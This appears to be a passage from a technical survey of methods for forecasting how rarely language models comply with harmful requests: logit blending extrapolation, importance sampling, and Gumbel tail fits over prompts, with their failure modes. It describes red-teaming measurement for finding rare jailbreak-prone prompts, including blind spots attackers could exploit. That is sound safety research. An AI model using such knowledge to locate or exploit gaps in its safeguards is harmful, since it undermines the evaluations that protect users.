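$$\ell_\alpha = \alpha\,\ell_{\text{base}} + (1-\alpha)\,\ell_{\text{variant}}$$

The blended model is the variant at $\alpha = 0$ and the base model at $\alpha = 1$. Logit path extrapolation measures how often the blended model complies with a harmful request at several values of $\alpha$. It fits a straight line to the logarithm of the rate, using only points where the rate is below 50 per cent, and extends the line to $\alpha = 1$ to estimate the base model's rate.

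The prediction depends on the relation staying linear beyond the last measured point. With 100 samples per point, the method can rarely measure a rate much below one in 100, and the rate it must predict may be a thousand times lower. Pernice and Aranguri found the relation approximately linear for Qwen3-4B and warn that it may not hold elsewhere.

The extrapolation would fail if the behaviour had two causes that responded differently to the blend. Suppose that replies which comply at once become ten times rarer with each step of 0.1, from one in ten at $\alpha = 0.2$ to one in a billion at $\alpha = 1$, while replies that refuse first and comply later occur once in 100,000 at every $\alpha$. The measurable points all come from the first kind, so the line through them predicts one in a billion, but the true rate is ten thousand times higher. More samples at the same points would only make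 the wrong line more precise. Importance sampling can also miss the second kind, but its estimate is correct on average.

The reported saving of up to 30 times is for ranking requests, not for estimating a rate. Pernice and Aranguri took requests with which the model never complied in 100 samples, and tried to predict which of them would produce compliance at least once in 100,000 samples. They measured how reliably each method ranked those requests above the rest, so multiplying all of a method's estimates by ten would not change its score. Logit path extrapolation also beat importance sampling on this test, but the importance sampling drew the whole response from the fully altered model, without the mixing, switching and tuning that Angell and colleagues use to keep the weights even.

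### Extending a trend across prompts

Jones and colleagues leave the model unaltered and extend a trend over prompts. They estimate the elicitation probability $p_i$ of each prompt in a small evaluation, and forecast the highest value that a much larger deployment will contain. The forecast uses the score

$$\psi_i = -\log(-\log p_i),$$

which increases with $p_i$. They assume that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the fraction of prompts scoring above $\psi$ falls in a straight line as $\psi$ rises. Extreme value theory, the mathematics of maxima, allows three general shapes for such a tail, and this is the one called Gumbel. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores and extend it to the score that one prompt in $n$ would exceed.

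In practice, every tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies the exponent of the highest probability by the same factor. If the worst of 100 prompts has a probability of $10^{-8}$ and the worst of 1,000 has $10^{-6}$, the factor is 0.75. The forecast is then about $10^{-4.5}$ for the worst of 10,000 prompts and $10^{-3.4}$ for the worst of 100,000.

Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models, using generated prompts that asked for dangerous chemical or biological information. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time, with an average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28 per cent missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average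 error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It underestimated the true value 72 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the Gumbel method.

The forecast assumes that the ten highest scores already lie on the straight part of the tail and that deployment prompts come from the same distribution as the evaluation prompts. If one user in 100,000 writes in a style that the evaluation never sampled, and the model handles that style badly, the fitted line does not account for those failures. Jones and colleagues also acknowledge that attackers may adapt their prompts to the model.

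For most of these tests, they used the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which a single pass through the model can calculate. Estimating the probability of any harmful reply takes repeated sampling, and they suggested importance sampling as a cheaper way. Angell and colleagues supply such estimates for 7,725 reworded requests, and use a random 30 per cent of them to forecast the rest. If $F(\tau)$ is the fraction of evaluation prompts with an elicitation probability of at most $\tau$, the chance that at least one of $n$ new prompts exceeds $\tau$ is

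$$1 - F(\tau)^n.$$

The forecasts agreed well with the remaining 70 per cent. However, nearly every request had rewordings in both groups, so the test was easier than forecasting for new requests. The formula also assumes no particular shape for the tail, so for any $\tau$ above the highest probability in the evaluation, $F(\tau)$ is 1 and the forecast is zero. The Gumbel line can extend beyond that probability, but it depends on the ten highest estimates, and when estimates are noisy, some of those ten will tend to be too high by chance.
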